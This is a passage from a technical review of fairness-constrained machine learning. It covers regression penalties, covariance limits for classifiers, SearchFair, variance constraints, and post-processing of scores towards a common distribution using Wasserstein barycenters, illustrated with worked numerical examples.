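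Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, avoid this by changing only the coefficients of the sensitive attributes. They add the ridge penalty λα² to the squared error and leave β unpenalized. Since A and U are uncorrelated, β keeps its ordinary value for every λ. The share that A explains falls steadily as λ increases, so searching over λ alone finds the right penalty. For P and Q, this gives the gap of 5.85 points and leaves the differences within groups unchanged.

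In theory, the ridge version is slightly less accurate than the exact solution. With one sensitive attribute, it increases squared error on the training data by 1/(1 − ε) times as much, or about 5% more when ε is 5%. In practice, Scutari and colleagues' model had lower errors on new data than Komiyama and colleagues' method at every limit above zero, although the difference was negligible on two of the five data sets. On some data sets it also fitted the training data better, which should be impossible if the other method finds the exact optimum. Scutari and colleagues attribute this to violated assumptions. For example, some sensitive attributes were so nearly redundant that the calculation became unstable.

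They also found a flaw in Komiyama and colleagues' experiments, which used ridge regression to remove the association between A and the features. Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients, so part of the association remains. In a simulated example, the flaw changed the measured share by 3% to 5% of its value at limits of 1% and 2%, and by up to 16% at a limit of 10%.

Access to A also matters in linear regression. Scutari and colleagues compared their model with one that limits the covariance between predictions and each sensitive attribute but has no separate term for A. When the limit was zero, the model without that term dropped every feature and gave everyone the same prediction, as the lender's regression on district alone did.

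For logistic regression and other generalised linear models, Scutari and colleagues replace explained variance with explained deviance, a measure of fit based on likelihood. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applies the explained-variance limit when the sensitive attribute is estimated. This limits dependence on the estimate, so a gap between the real groups can remain if the estimate is poor.

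### What a limit of zero leaves out

With ε = 0, the coefficient of A must be zero and the predictions are uncorrelated with A. For two groups, the covariance identity then gives mean parity. Scutari and colleagues describe such predictions as independent of A, but the method guarantees only zero covariance, so differences in spread, such as the one between P and Q, remain.

A positive limit can also increase inequality at a particular cut-off. Pass rates at a cut-off of 80 were equal before the adjustment, but with a gap of 5.85 points, 1.4% of P and 3.1% of Q score above 80.

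For a numerical attribute, the limit does not guarantee even equal means. For example, an insurer's risk score that is high for both the young and the old can be uncorrelated with age. Komiyama and colleagues handle such cases by adding nonlinear functions of the sensitive attributes and the other features before removing the association. If the insurer treats the square of age as a second sensitive attribute, the limit also covers this pattern. The nonlinear versions predicted much better than the linear one on data about reoffending and law students, but no better on data about crime rates and incomes.

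### Penalties that include the variance

The regression methods above treat equal averages as the goal, and Kamishima and colleagues' early recommendation algorithms did the same. Those algorithms predict how a user would rate an item, such as a film. During training, they minimise

squared error + η × (μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average predicted ratings in two groups of users or items, and η sets the weight of the penalty.

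In 2018, Kamishima and colleagues replaced the squared difference with measures that also use the variances. One is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero if two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions it equals

(μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + ½ ln[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)].

The first term compares the means and the second the standard deviations. For P and Q, they are

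100/(4 × 325) = 0.077 and ½ ln(325/300) = 0.040,

which add up to 0.117. Matching the means removes the first term and leaves 0.040. A penalty on the means would then have nothing left to correct, whereas the Bhattacharyya penalty keeps pushing the standard deviations together.

Dividing every prediction by ten would shrink the squared difference in means but leave the Bhattacharyya distance unchanged, because the means and standard deviations shrink by the same factor. The share of variance explained by A also has the advantage of being unaffected by this rescaling.

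Kamishima and colleagues' other new penalty estimates the mutual information between ratings and group, again by treating the ratings as normally distributed. Their tests on ratings of films and sushi showed the advantage of including the variance.

A penalty does not guarantee a gap of any particular size, so the designer has to raise η and measure the result. The formula that assumes normal scores can also miss large group differences when scores are not normal, and it gives the lender's shifted district scores a penalty of zero.

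### Direct and indirect effects

Knowing that two groups' predictions differ doesn't tell a designer which part of the model is responsible. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, divide the difference into parts. For a linear model with normally distributed features, they measure the departure from independence by

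Var(E[f | A]) + Var(SD(f | A)),

the variance of the groups' average predictions plus the variance of their standard deviations. For P and Q, the first term is 25 and the second is 6.25, so the means account for 80% of the total.

If the model is f = b₀ + αA + βᵀX, the first term has three parts:

- α²Var(A) is the direct effect, which comes from using A itself.
- Var(βᵀμ_A) is the indirect effect, which arises because the groups' average features, μ_A, differ.
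- 2αCov(A, βᵀμ_A) is the interaction, which is negative if the direct and indirect effects work against each other.

The variance of the standard deviations is also an indirect effect. It arises when features vary more, or are more strongly correlated, in one group than in another.

The parts cancel in the lender's equal-means regression, 0.35 + 0.5 × North − 0.3 × A, where North is 1 for applicants from the North and A is 1 for Group 1. The direct and indirect effects are each 0.0225 and the interaction is −0.045, so the total is zero. The model reaches mean parity by using A to offset the advantage that Group 1 gets from living in the North. An auditor who wanted the model to ignore group membership would still object to this use of A.

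Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies independence under their assumptions. It standardises the predictions within each group, then gives every group the same mean and standard deviation, which are the averages of the groups' original values. For P and Q, the shared mean is 55 and the shared standard deviation is 12.5. Each feature's coefficient grows by 25% in P and shrinks by 17% in Q, and each group gets its own intercept. A single set of coefficients couldn't do this, because it would scale both groups' predictions alike.

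Tierny and colleagues tested the predictor on data about crime in US communities, law students' grades and the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. The sensitive attributes were, respectively, the Black share of a community's population, race and ethnicity. The table gives the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the predictions for any two groups.

| Model | Crime | Grades | Blood pressure |
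|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with A | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Regression without A | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Regression with A, direct effect then removed | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Equal means and standard deviations | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

For grades, most of the group difference came from the direct use of race. Fitting the model with race and then removing its effect worked better than leaving race out from the start, as expected from Johnson and colleagues' analysis of legitimate features. For crime and blood pressure, removing the direct effect did little to reduce the group difference, because the other features accounted for almost all of it.

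Equalising the means and standard deviations hardly changed the error for grades or blood pressure, but it raised the root mean squared error for crime from 0.15 to 0.19. The remaining distance of 0.12 shows that the crime predictions were not fully independent of the attribute. Equalising guarantees independence only if each group's predictions are normally distributed and the estimates of their means and standard deviations are accurate.

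## Training classifiers and other models under a constraint

Linear regression can equalise average predictions across groups exactly. But a lender who makes yes-or-no decisions needs equal selection rates, which are much harder to build into training.

### Why selection rates are hard to constrain

Suppose a classifier accepts everyone whose score f(x) is above zero. A designer can turn any other cut-off into zero by changing the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every score. A group's selection rate is the average of a step function that equals 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise. Most training methods improve a model through many small adjustments, each in the direction that helps most. But a small adjustment usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the selection rates stay the same and the training method can't use them to choose a direction.

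The models with equal selection rates also do not form a convex set. Take groups P and Q, with mean scores of 60 and 50 and standard deviations of 10 and 15. A cut-off of 0 passes almost everyone in both groups, and a cut-off of 80 passes 2.3% of each. A cut-off of 40, halfway between them, passes 97.7% of P and 74.8% of Q. A training method that moves step by step can therefore stop at a model far from the best one available.

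An exact approach gives each person a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches the possible combinations. Olfat and Aswani (2017) tried this with commercial software in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* and found it far too slow except on very small data sets.

### A limit on covariance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the step function with the score itself. They look for the classifier with the lowest training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) subject to

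| (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − ā) f(xᵢ) | ≤ c,

where aᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, ā is the average of these values, and c is the limit. The left side is the size of the covariance between A and the score, so for two groups a limit of zero requires mean parity. In a linear classifier the covariance is a linear function of the coefficients, and the training problem stays convex. The lender needs A to train the model but not to use it.

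Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while letting the training loss rise by no more than a set amount, such as 5%. They intended this for employers who rely on the business-necessity defence and want as little disparate impact as their needs allow. Another version limits each person's loss separately, which can keep chosen people from being rejected if the ordinary classifier accepted them.

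The experiments used logistic regression and support vector machines on income data for 45,222 people and marketing data for 41,188 bank clients. As covariance fell, the ratio of selection rates rose, and at zero covariance it was close to 1 on the training data. Preferential sampling, which duplicates or drops borderline training records, never reached a ratio of four fifths.

On the income data, the constraint changed some men's decisions from yes to no and some women's from no to yes. On the bank data, where the sensitive attribute was whether a client was between 25 and 60, the same constraint only changed decisions from yes to no for clients outside that range, because this reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues point out that a bank may care more about finding new subscribers than about dropping existing ones. When they protected those clients' yes decisions with limits on individual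 losses, the classifier accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate at the same ratio.

Zafar and colleagues observed the link between covariance and selection rates in these experiments but had no proof of it. They expected the exact relationship to depend on the classifier and the data.

### How a model can meet the limit and remain unequal

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that zero covariance does not guarantee equal pass rates. One reason is that the constraint does not restrict the intercept, which determines how many people pass. Adding a constant b to every score changes the covariance by b × (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − ā), which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. If groups P and Q both have a mean score of 55 but keep their different spreads, the covariance is zero wherever the cut-off lies. Half of each group passes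 at a cut-off of 55, but at 75 the pass rates are 2.3% for P and 9.1% for Q.

A flexible model can also meet the limit on covariance without changing any decisions. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to the people it accepts and −1 to those it rejects, and accepts 60 of the 100 applicants in Group 1 and 30 of the 100 in Group 2. The average scores are 0.2 and −0.4. Raising the score of one accepted applicant in Group 2 from 1 to 61 brings that group's average to 0.2 and the covariance to zero, but the classifier still accepts the same people.

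Training usually includes a penalty on large coefficients, which makes such extreme scores less likely. Lohaus and colleagues varied this penalty and the covariance limit together on 1,000 records from the US income data. When the penalty was small, tightening the limit did not change the gap in selection rates.

They then trained classifiers on 10,000 of the income records, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a covariance limit of zero. The flexible model in the table uses a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries. Gaps are in percentage points.

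| Method | Linear model: gap, error | Flexible model: gap, error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 25, 19% | 21, 18% |
| Zero covariance | 0, 24% | 20, 18% |
| SearchFair | 0, 24% | 1, 24% |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0, 24% | 0, 24% |

In the flexible model, the covariance limit reduced the difference in average scores from 0.52 to 0.02, but the gap in selection rates hardly changed. The linear model closed the gap only by giving almost everyone the same prediction. SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, was no more accurate.

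SearchFair was more useful on other data. On Dutch census records, the flexible model had a gap of 13 points and an error of 20% under the covariance limit, and a gap of 2 points and an error of 23% under SearchFair. Giving everyone the same prediction would be wrong 48% of the time. Another task was to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were smiling. Even for the linear model, the covariance limit reduced the gap only from 25 points to 21, while SearchFair reduced it to 2 and raised the error from 16% to 19%. The groups' average scores in SearchFair's model still differed by 0.42, so a strict covariance limit would have excluded this model, although its decisions were nearly independent of sex.

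In all these tests, Lohaus and colleagues chose the remaining settings, such as the penalty on large coefficients, for accuracy alone. When they considered only settings that kept the gap below 5 points, the covariance limit worked much better on most data sets, though the linear model still failed on the photographs. A designer can therefore avoid many of these failures by measuring the actual selection rates while choosing the settings.

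### Searching for the right penalty

SearchFair builds that measurement into training. It minimises

loss + λR(f) + β‖f‖²,

where the last term is the usual penalty on large coefficients and R is a convex substitute for the gap in selection rates. R keeps the sign of the gap, so lowering it always shifts decisions in favour of the same group.

At λ = 0, training gives the ordinary classifier, which favours one group, and at a large enough λ the classifier favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ, so it is zero at some value in between. The algorithm finds that value by repeatedly halving an interval of λ values. In each round, it trains a classifier at the midpoint, measures the actual gap, and keeps the half in which the gap changes sign. After ten rounds, an interval that ran from 0 to 1 is less than a thousandth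 wide, and the algorithm returns whichever end has the smaller gap. The method has no tolerance setting, but a designer who can accept a gap of two points may stop as soon as the measured gap is below that.

The guarantee applies to the gap in the whole population. In practice the algorithm measures the gap on the training data, so sampling error remains. The proof also does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

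Lohaus and colleagues also examined an earlier method that limits a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound on the gap. On their example data, no linear classifier could satisfy both limits with equal tolerances of 1.13 or less. Since a gap in selection rates can never exceed 1, the method guaranteed nothing about the size of the gap on that data.

### Equal probabilities and equal decisions

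Many classifiers estimate the probability of a positive response, and a designer might try to make these probabilities independent of the sensitive attribute. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes model-based independence, which holds if decisions drawn at random with the model's probabilities would be independent of the sensitive attribute, from actual independence, which holds if the decisions people receive are independent of it.

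The lender's shifted district scores satisfy only the first. They average 0.45 in both groups, so a lottery that used each score as the chance of a loan would approve 45% of each group. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

The two can differ even when base rates are equal and every probability is correct, as an example adapted from Kamishima and colleagues shows. Suppose 40% of each group would repay, and the lender knows one yes-or-no fact about each applicant. In the first group, the fact is true of 50% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In the second, the figures are 40% and 30%. An applicant of whom the fact is true then has a 62.5% chance of repaying in the first group but only a 47% chance in the second. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves 32% of the first group and nobody in the second.

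A wrong model is another source of error. Some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, model how the features are distributed. They can satisfy independence under the modeled distribution even when real applicants' features are distributed differently. On the Dutch census data, a naive Bayes model that satisfied independence in this way had an actual gap of 34.6 points, compared with 15.9 points for an ordinary naive Bayes model that left out the sensitive attribute.

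Kamishima and colleagues compared two versions of logistic regression. The first penalizes mutual information between group and the model's probabilities, and the second penalizes mutual information between group and the model's decisions.

| Penalty | Income data: accuracy, gap | Dutch census: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2%, 17.2 | 81.9%, 17.1 |
| On probabilities | 81.4%, 5.6 | 79.0%, 16.1 |
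| On decisions | 82.8%, 0.8 | 71.6%, 0.1 |

The first version's smaller gap on the income data is less impressive than it looks, because the model predicted a high income for only 5% of people when 23.5% had one. Penalising the decisions nearly closed the gap on both data sets but lowered accuracy on the Dutch data by ten percentage points. Part of that loss probably comes from the difficulty of training. This penalty contains the step function again, so Kamishima and colleagues had to use a search method that doesn't need slopes. When they instead fitted an ordinary logistic regression for each group and then moved the groups' cut-offs, accuracy was 77.8% with an equally small gap.

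They also created artificial data with two sets of labels, fair ones that were independent of group and biased ones that were not. They trained every model on the biased labels. Ordinary logistic regression predicted 98.4% of the biased labels correctly but only 89.4% of the fair ones. The penalty on probabilities raised accuracy on the fair labels to 92.0%, and the penalty on decisions raised it to 90.6%. As in Johnson and colleagues' wine experiment, the fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels.

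### Constraining the variance as well

A lender who may change the cut-off later needs selection rates to be equal at every cut-off, not just the current one. Olfat and Aswani describe this requirement with an ROC curve, which here plots one group's selection rate against the other's at every cut-off. If the score is independent of group, the curve is the diagonal. The curve's greatest vertical distance from the diagonal is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' score distributions.

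Their support vector machine limits the difference between the groups' average scores, as Zafar and colleagues' does, and adds a limit on the difference in variance:

| wᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)w | ≤ s.

The vector w holds the model's coefficients, and Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the groups' covariance matrices. The new condition is not convex when some combinations of features vary more in one group and some vary more in the other. Olfat and Aswani handle this with repeated tangent approximations, which the later hierarchy of moment constraints also uses.

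They improved on the obvious way of doing this. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 5 and 2 in the first group and 4 and 4 in the second. The difference between the variances of the scores is

(5w₁² + 2w₂²) − (4w₁² + 4w₂²) = w₁² − 2w₂².

The obvious method replaces the whole second bracket with a tangent. Olfat and Aswani first cancel what the groups have in common, so only 2w₂² needs a tangent and the approximation is closer. When features are correlated, they do the same with the eigenvectors of Σ₁ − Σ₀, the separate directions in which one group varies more than the other. In practice, they penalize the difference in variance instead of setting a strict limit, so the problem always has a solution. The algorithm starts from the classifier with similar means and may miss the best solution.

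On 200 artificial records from two groups with different covariances, the groups' score distributions remained visibly different when the classifier was trained to limit only the difference in their means. They became almost identical when training also limited the difference in their variances. On data about wines and German borrowers, a small penalty on the difference in variance often improved both parity and accuracy, while a large penalty improved parity further but reduced accuracy.

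### Constraining every cut-off

Agarwal and colleagues devised a method that enforces their tolerance on pass rates at every cut-off and works with any model that can learn from weighted examples.

With scores between 0 and 1, that is an infinite number of conditions. The first step is to round every score down to a grid of N values, such as 1/40, 2/40 and so on up to 1. The pass rates can then change only at the N grid values, so N conditions per group are enough. Rounding raises the loss by at most 1/N.

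The second step turns the prediction of a number into a series of yes-or-no questions. For each person and each grid value z, the model predicts whether the score should be at least z. Each yes has a penalty, chosen so that the total penalty equals the original loss apart from a constant. If the loss is half the squared error, the penalty for a yes at z is z − y for someone with response y. For a borrower who repaid 60% of a loan, a yes at 0.2 has a penalty of −0.4, which reduces the total, and a yes at 0.9 has a penalty of 0.3. The total penalty is lowest when the answers are yes up to 0.6 and no above it, which amounts to predicting 0.6. One score function gives all the answers, so nobody can pass a high cut-off and fail a lower one.

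The third step adds the fairness conditions as penalties. If too many members of a group pass at z, the algorithm raises the penalty for a yes for that group at z. If too few pass, it lowers the penalty. With the penalties fixed, finding the best model is an ordinary weighted classification problem with no fairness condition. The algorithm solves it, measures which conditions the new model breaks, adjusts the penalties, and repeats until changing either the model or the penalties would make little difference.

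The lender keeps the models from all these rounds and picks one at random to score each person. This randomness avoids the nonconvexity that makes selection rates hard to constrain. A cut-off of 40 gives P and Q very different pass rates, but a coin toss between cut-offs of 0 and 80 passes about 51% of each group, because the pass rates of a random mixture are the averages of the original rates. However, two identical applicants can get different scores by luck.

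Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the trained predictor's loss is close to that of the best randomised predictor within the tolerance. For typical models, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A group's pass rate may fall outside the tolerance by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n_a, where n_a is the number of group members in the training data. This amount can therefore be about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

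These results assume that the learning algorithm solves each weighted classification problem properly, which is often impractical. With 40 grid values, each record becomes 40 records, so the half of the income data that Agarwal and colleagues used for training would grow to nearly a million records. They ran this version only on data sets of about 2,000 records. For larger data sets, they used a shortcut that keeps one record per person but replaces the response with a target based on the original response and the current penalties. The shortcut is much faster but lacks the full guarantee.

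In tests on incomes, law students' grades and crime rates, the method greatly reduced the largest difference in pass rates, usually with little increase in loss, though the trade-off was larger on the crime data. For grades and crime, the method gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than Johnson and colleagues' equal-means regression. On the income data, an earlier method that equalises selection rates at just one cut-off did slightly better, even when Agarwal and colleagues measured the difference over all cut-offs. They attribute this result to the shortcut.

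### What happens to individual predictions

Group measures don't show how much one person's prediction changes. In *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) compared predictions for the same cases before and after applying Agarwal and colleagues' method. On the crime data, a tolerance of 0.01 reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from 0.485 to 0.063. The average prediction fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one community's fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.12.

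If these predictions were insurance premiums, the insurer would lose revenue, and customers with large increases might leave. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest subtracting the average change from every new prediction, which restores the insurer's total revenue. An insurer could also refuse to raise anyone's premium, but this would cost more and could bring back some of the difference between groups.

In Ruf and Detyniecki's results on the income data, ordinary logistic regression had a distance of 0.14. The distance fell to 0.11 with a tolerance of 0.10, but rose to 0.47 with a tolerance of 0.01. A stricter requirement should not make the groups' scores so much more different, and Ruf and Detyniecki don't explain why it did. The reversal conflicts with Agarwal and colleagues' results on the same data, so it may reflect a fault in the set-up. Ruf and Detyniecki would have missed it if they had relied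 on the tolerance instead of measuring the finished model.

### Penalties and adversaries

Neural networks rarely come with guarantees like these, and their designers usually add a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ × (dependence between predictions and A).

Mutual information, which Kamishima and colleagues used, is one choice. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the version in the widely used toolkit AIF360 works only for logistic regression.

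Kernel penalties such as HSIC use the average similarity of scores within each group (S₁₁ and S₀₀) and between groups (S₁₀). The bracket in the two-group formula for HSIC, S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀, is the square of another common penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The factor in front of the bracket is 0.0625 for groups of equal size but 0.0023 if one group makes up 5% of the population. At the same λ, HSIC therefore penalises a given difference about 28 times less in the second case than in the first.

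Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that uses the logarithms of the same three averages:

log S₁₁ + log S₀₀ − 2 log S₁₀.

This estimates the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. For normal distributions, it is the sum of the same two terms as the Bhattacharyya distance, but with the term for the means multiplied by four and the term for the standard deviations multiplied by two. For P and Q, the divergence is 0.308 + 0.080 = 0.388.

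Liu and colleagues support their choice with a theorem that, for normal distributions, this divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure whose value depends on which group comes first. P and Q are a counterexample. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is

ln(15/10) + (10² + 10²)/(2 × 15²) − 1/2 = 0.350,

which is less than 0.388. Even if the theorem were true, a smaller number would not make a better penalty, since the designer can multiply any penalty by a different λ. The experiments are better evidence. On four sets of tabular data and one of images, Liu and colleagues found that the new penalty reduced gaps in selection rates while keeping accuracy competitive, and that its results were less sensitive to the settings than those of earlier penalties.

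Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict A from the main model's predictions or internal features. The main model learns to predict the response while making the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. If the best possible adversary does no better than chance, the predictions are independent of A. A weak adversary may do no better than chance even when the predictions depend on A. Suppose P and Q have the same mean score but different standard deviations, and the adversary is a logistic regression whose only input is the score. Its best fit gives the score zero weight, so it detects no dependence. An adversary that also had the square of the score as an input would detect the difference in spread.

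### Comparing the methods

Choosing among these methods requires tests under equal conditions, which the original papers rarely provide. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that reported accuracies on the US income data differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers, partly because researchers had prepared the data differently. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets, preparing the data the same way for every method. HSIC gave the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, although few researchers had used it as a baseline. Changing λ generally controlled the trade-off well, but apparently not in adversarial training.

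Han and colleagues also found that some popular data sets are poor tests of fairness methods. Over ten runs on data about 1,000 German borrowers, ordinary classifiers had an average gap between men and women of 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If a method appears to halve such a gap, the reduction may only be due to a lucky split of the data. On the income data, the gap was 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a reduction by half would be clear.

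More recent studies have run broader tests. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), for example, applies seven methods, including adversarial training and an earlier classification method by Agarwal and others, to 136 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, with five different splits of each.

A model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but not on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) examines this for several methods, including penalties on average predictions and on HSIC. For each training-set size, the experiments use 21 samples and split each at random 50 times, for a total of 1,050 splits. This much repetition is necessary because chance alone produces sizeable gaps between groups. If a model selects 30% of each group in the population, the gap in selection rates measured on a test set of 500 people from each group has a standard error of 2.9 percentage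 points.

Comparing selection rates and accuracy can also miss harm to calibration. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing demographic information can create new bias. It compares models trained with MMD penalties or adversarial training with ordinary models, while varying the difference in base rates between groups. Some tests on tabular data remove half or three quarters of the positive examples from the group that already has fewer, and tests on chest X-rays remove half of the positive examples among women. Besides gaps in selection and error rates, the study measures whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low in each group. This measure matters most when base rates differ, because a model with equal average predictions for both groups must then overestimate the probability in one group relative to the other.

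## Moving scores towards a common distribution

An organisation that already has a trained model can adjust its scores without changing the model, which researchers call post-processing. If the adjustment may use the sensitive attribute A, an exact formula gives the most accurate score that satisfies full independence. The same formula shows how much accuracy is lost when the adjustment closes only part of the gap between groups.

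### Comparing groups rank by rank

The method compares people who hold the same rank within their own groups. Write q(u) for the score that a share u of a group falls below, so that q(0.5) is the group's median. In the example of groups P and Q, with means of 60 and 50 and standard deviations of 10 and 15,

q_P(u) = 60 + 10z and q_Q(u) = 50 + 15z,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability u. The gap between the groups at that rank is 10 − 5z. It is 10 points at the median, 20 points two standard deviations below it, and zero two standard deviations above it.

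Wasserstein distances summarise these gaps:

- W₁ is the average size of the gap over all ranks.
- W₂ is the square root of the average squared gap.
- W∞ is the largest gap at any rank.

For P and Q, W₁ is 10.1 points and W₂ is √(100 + 25), or 11.2 points. W∞ is infinite for exactly normal scores because the gap keeps growing towards the extremes, but it is finite on any real scale because scores have a minimum and a maximum.

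All three distances measure how far people's scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Pairing people by rank keeps that movement as small as possible. To see why for squared distances, suppose one group has scores a < b and the other has scores c < d. Pairing by rank matches a with c and b with d. Matching a with d and b with c instead raises the total squared distance by 2(b − a)(d − c), which is positive.

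### The most accurate independent score

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the best score under squared error. The rule looks up a person's rank within their own group, finds the score at that rank in every group, and returns the average of those scores, weighted by group size. If F_s(f) is the rank of score f within group s, and p_r is the share of the population in group r, the new score is

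g = Σ p_r × q_r(F_s(f)), summed over all groups r.

With two equally large groups, the new score is halfway between the groups' scores at that rank.

| Share of own group scoring lower | Score in P | Score in Q | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 15.9% | 50 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 84.1% | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |
| 97.7% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 95 | 92.5 |

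Both groups now have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12.5. Quantile repair applies the same averaging to a feature before training.

The proof assumes that the ordinary score f is the average response among people with the same features and the same A. The mean squared error of any other score g then equals that of f plus the average of (f − g)², so the best independent score is the one with the smallest average squared change from f. For any common distribution, moving each group's scores to it by rank minimizes this change. The best value at each rank is then the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size, because a weighted average minimizes the weighted squared distance to several numbers.

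In the example, each person moves by half the gap at their rank, which is 5 − 2.5z points. Full independence therefore adds the average square of that, 25 + 6.25 = 31.25, to the mean squared error. Equalising the means accounts for 25 and equalising the spread for 6.25. For two groups, the increase is p₁p₂W₂², so it also depends on group sizes. The same gaps would add only 5.9 if one group made up 5% of the population.

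The formula needs scores without ties, so if many people share a score, as in the lender's district model, the designer has to break ties at random. Under the rank rule, 20% of each group then get 0.7, 60% get 0.45 and 20% get 0.2. Unlike the lender's equal-means regression, this score gives equal approval rates at every cut-off. But 60 of Group 1's 80 Northerners, chosen at random, drop to 0.45 while the other 20 keep 0.7. The rule adds 0.0375 to the squared error, compared with 0.0225 for the equal-means regression.

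### Who moves towards whom

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of employees, and at every rank its members earn $10,000 less than the majority. At the median, the minority earns $50,000 and the majority $60,000. Under the rule, both earn 0.2 × 50,000 + 0.8 × 60,000 = $58,000. Each minority employee at this rank gains $8,000 and each majority employee loses $2,000. The total wage bill stays the same because there are four majority employees for each minority employee.

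A designer can choose other weights. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) compares weights proportional to group size with equal weights and with weights that favour the smaller group.

| Weight on the minority | Salary at the median | Change for minority | Change for majority | Average change per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
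| 20% | $58,000 | +$8,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $55,000 | +$5,000 | −$5,000 | −$3,000 |
| 80% | $52,000 | +$2,000 | −$8,000 | −$6,000 |

Every row satisfies independence, so an employer could adopt the last one, call it fair, and cut its wage bill. Independence requires the groups to match but doesn't set the level at which they match, and that level will matter to people who lose $8,000.

### Estimating the ranks

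In practice nobody knows the groups' exact score distributions, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate them from a sample of people from each group, without needing to know those people's responses. They split each group's sample in half, using one half to find a new person's rank and the other to find the score at that rank. They also add a tiny random number to every score to break ties.

The new scores are close to independent of group, whatever the original model and however its scores are distributed. On average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups' new scores is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller sample. This limit is 0.06 for 10,000 people but 0.60 for 100, which guarantees very little, although the actual distance will usually be smaller. Accuracy does depend on the original model, because the rule keeps each person's estimated rank within their group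 even when that rank is wrong.

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, shows that building independence into training often has little advantage over adjusting the scores afterwards. The paper studies how quickly worst-case error can fall for algorithms that reach full independence as the sample grows. If an ordinary regression method learns as fast as possible, adjusting its scores afterwards also achieves the best possible rate for an independent score, up to a constant factor. The result assumes that the score distributions are well behaved, that the adjustment is no harder to learn than the regression itself, and that the adjustment may use A.

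### Closing part of the gap

A designer who finds an added error of 31.25 too large can move the scores only part of the way. If each score moves half as far, half of the gap remains at every rank, and the added error falls to a quarter of its size, about 7.8, because it depends on the square of the movement. P then has a mean of 57.5 and Q a mean of 52.5, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance falls from 0.34 to 0.18.

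| Share of each gap removed | Added squared error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 29% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.8 |
| 75% | 17.6 |
| 90% | 25.3 |
| 100% | 31.25 |

Removing the first tenth of the gap raises the error by 0.3, and the last tenth raises it by 5.9. This is a good reason to tolerate a small gap when accuracy matters and nobody needs exact equality.

Chzhen and Schreuder set the tolerance relative to the ordinary score. They measure unfairness by the average squared distance between the groups' scores and the common distribution, which for the ordinary scores of P and Q is again 31.25. A designer picks a fraction α and requires the new score to have at most α times the original unfairness. The most accurate score that meets the requirement is

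√α × (ordinary score) + (1 − √α) × (fully independent score),

and it adds (1 − √α)² times the cost of full independence. No other score is both more accurate and fairer by this measure. The rule also preserves the order of people within each group.

Because the measure uses squares, setting α to one half leaves 71%, rather than half, of the gap between the groups at every rank. To halve the gaps, the designer has to set α to one quarter.

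Chzhen and Schreuder proved that any method that reliably meets the tolerance has an error, measured from the ideal ordinary score, of at least (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness. Collecting more data doesn't lower this minimum and only reduces the separate error from estimating the model.

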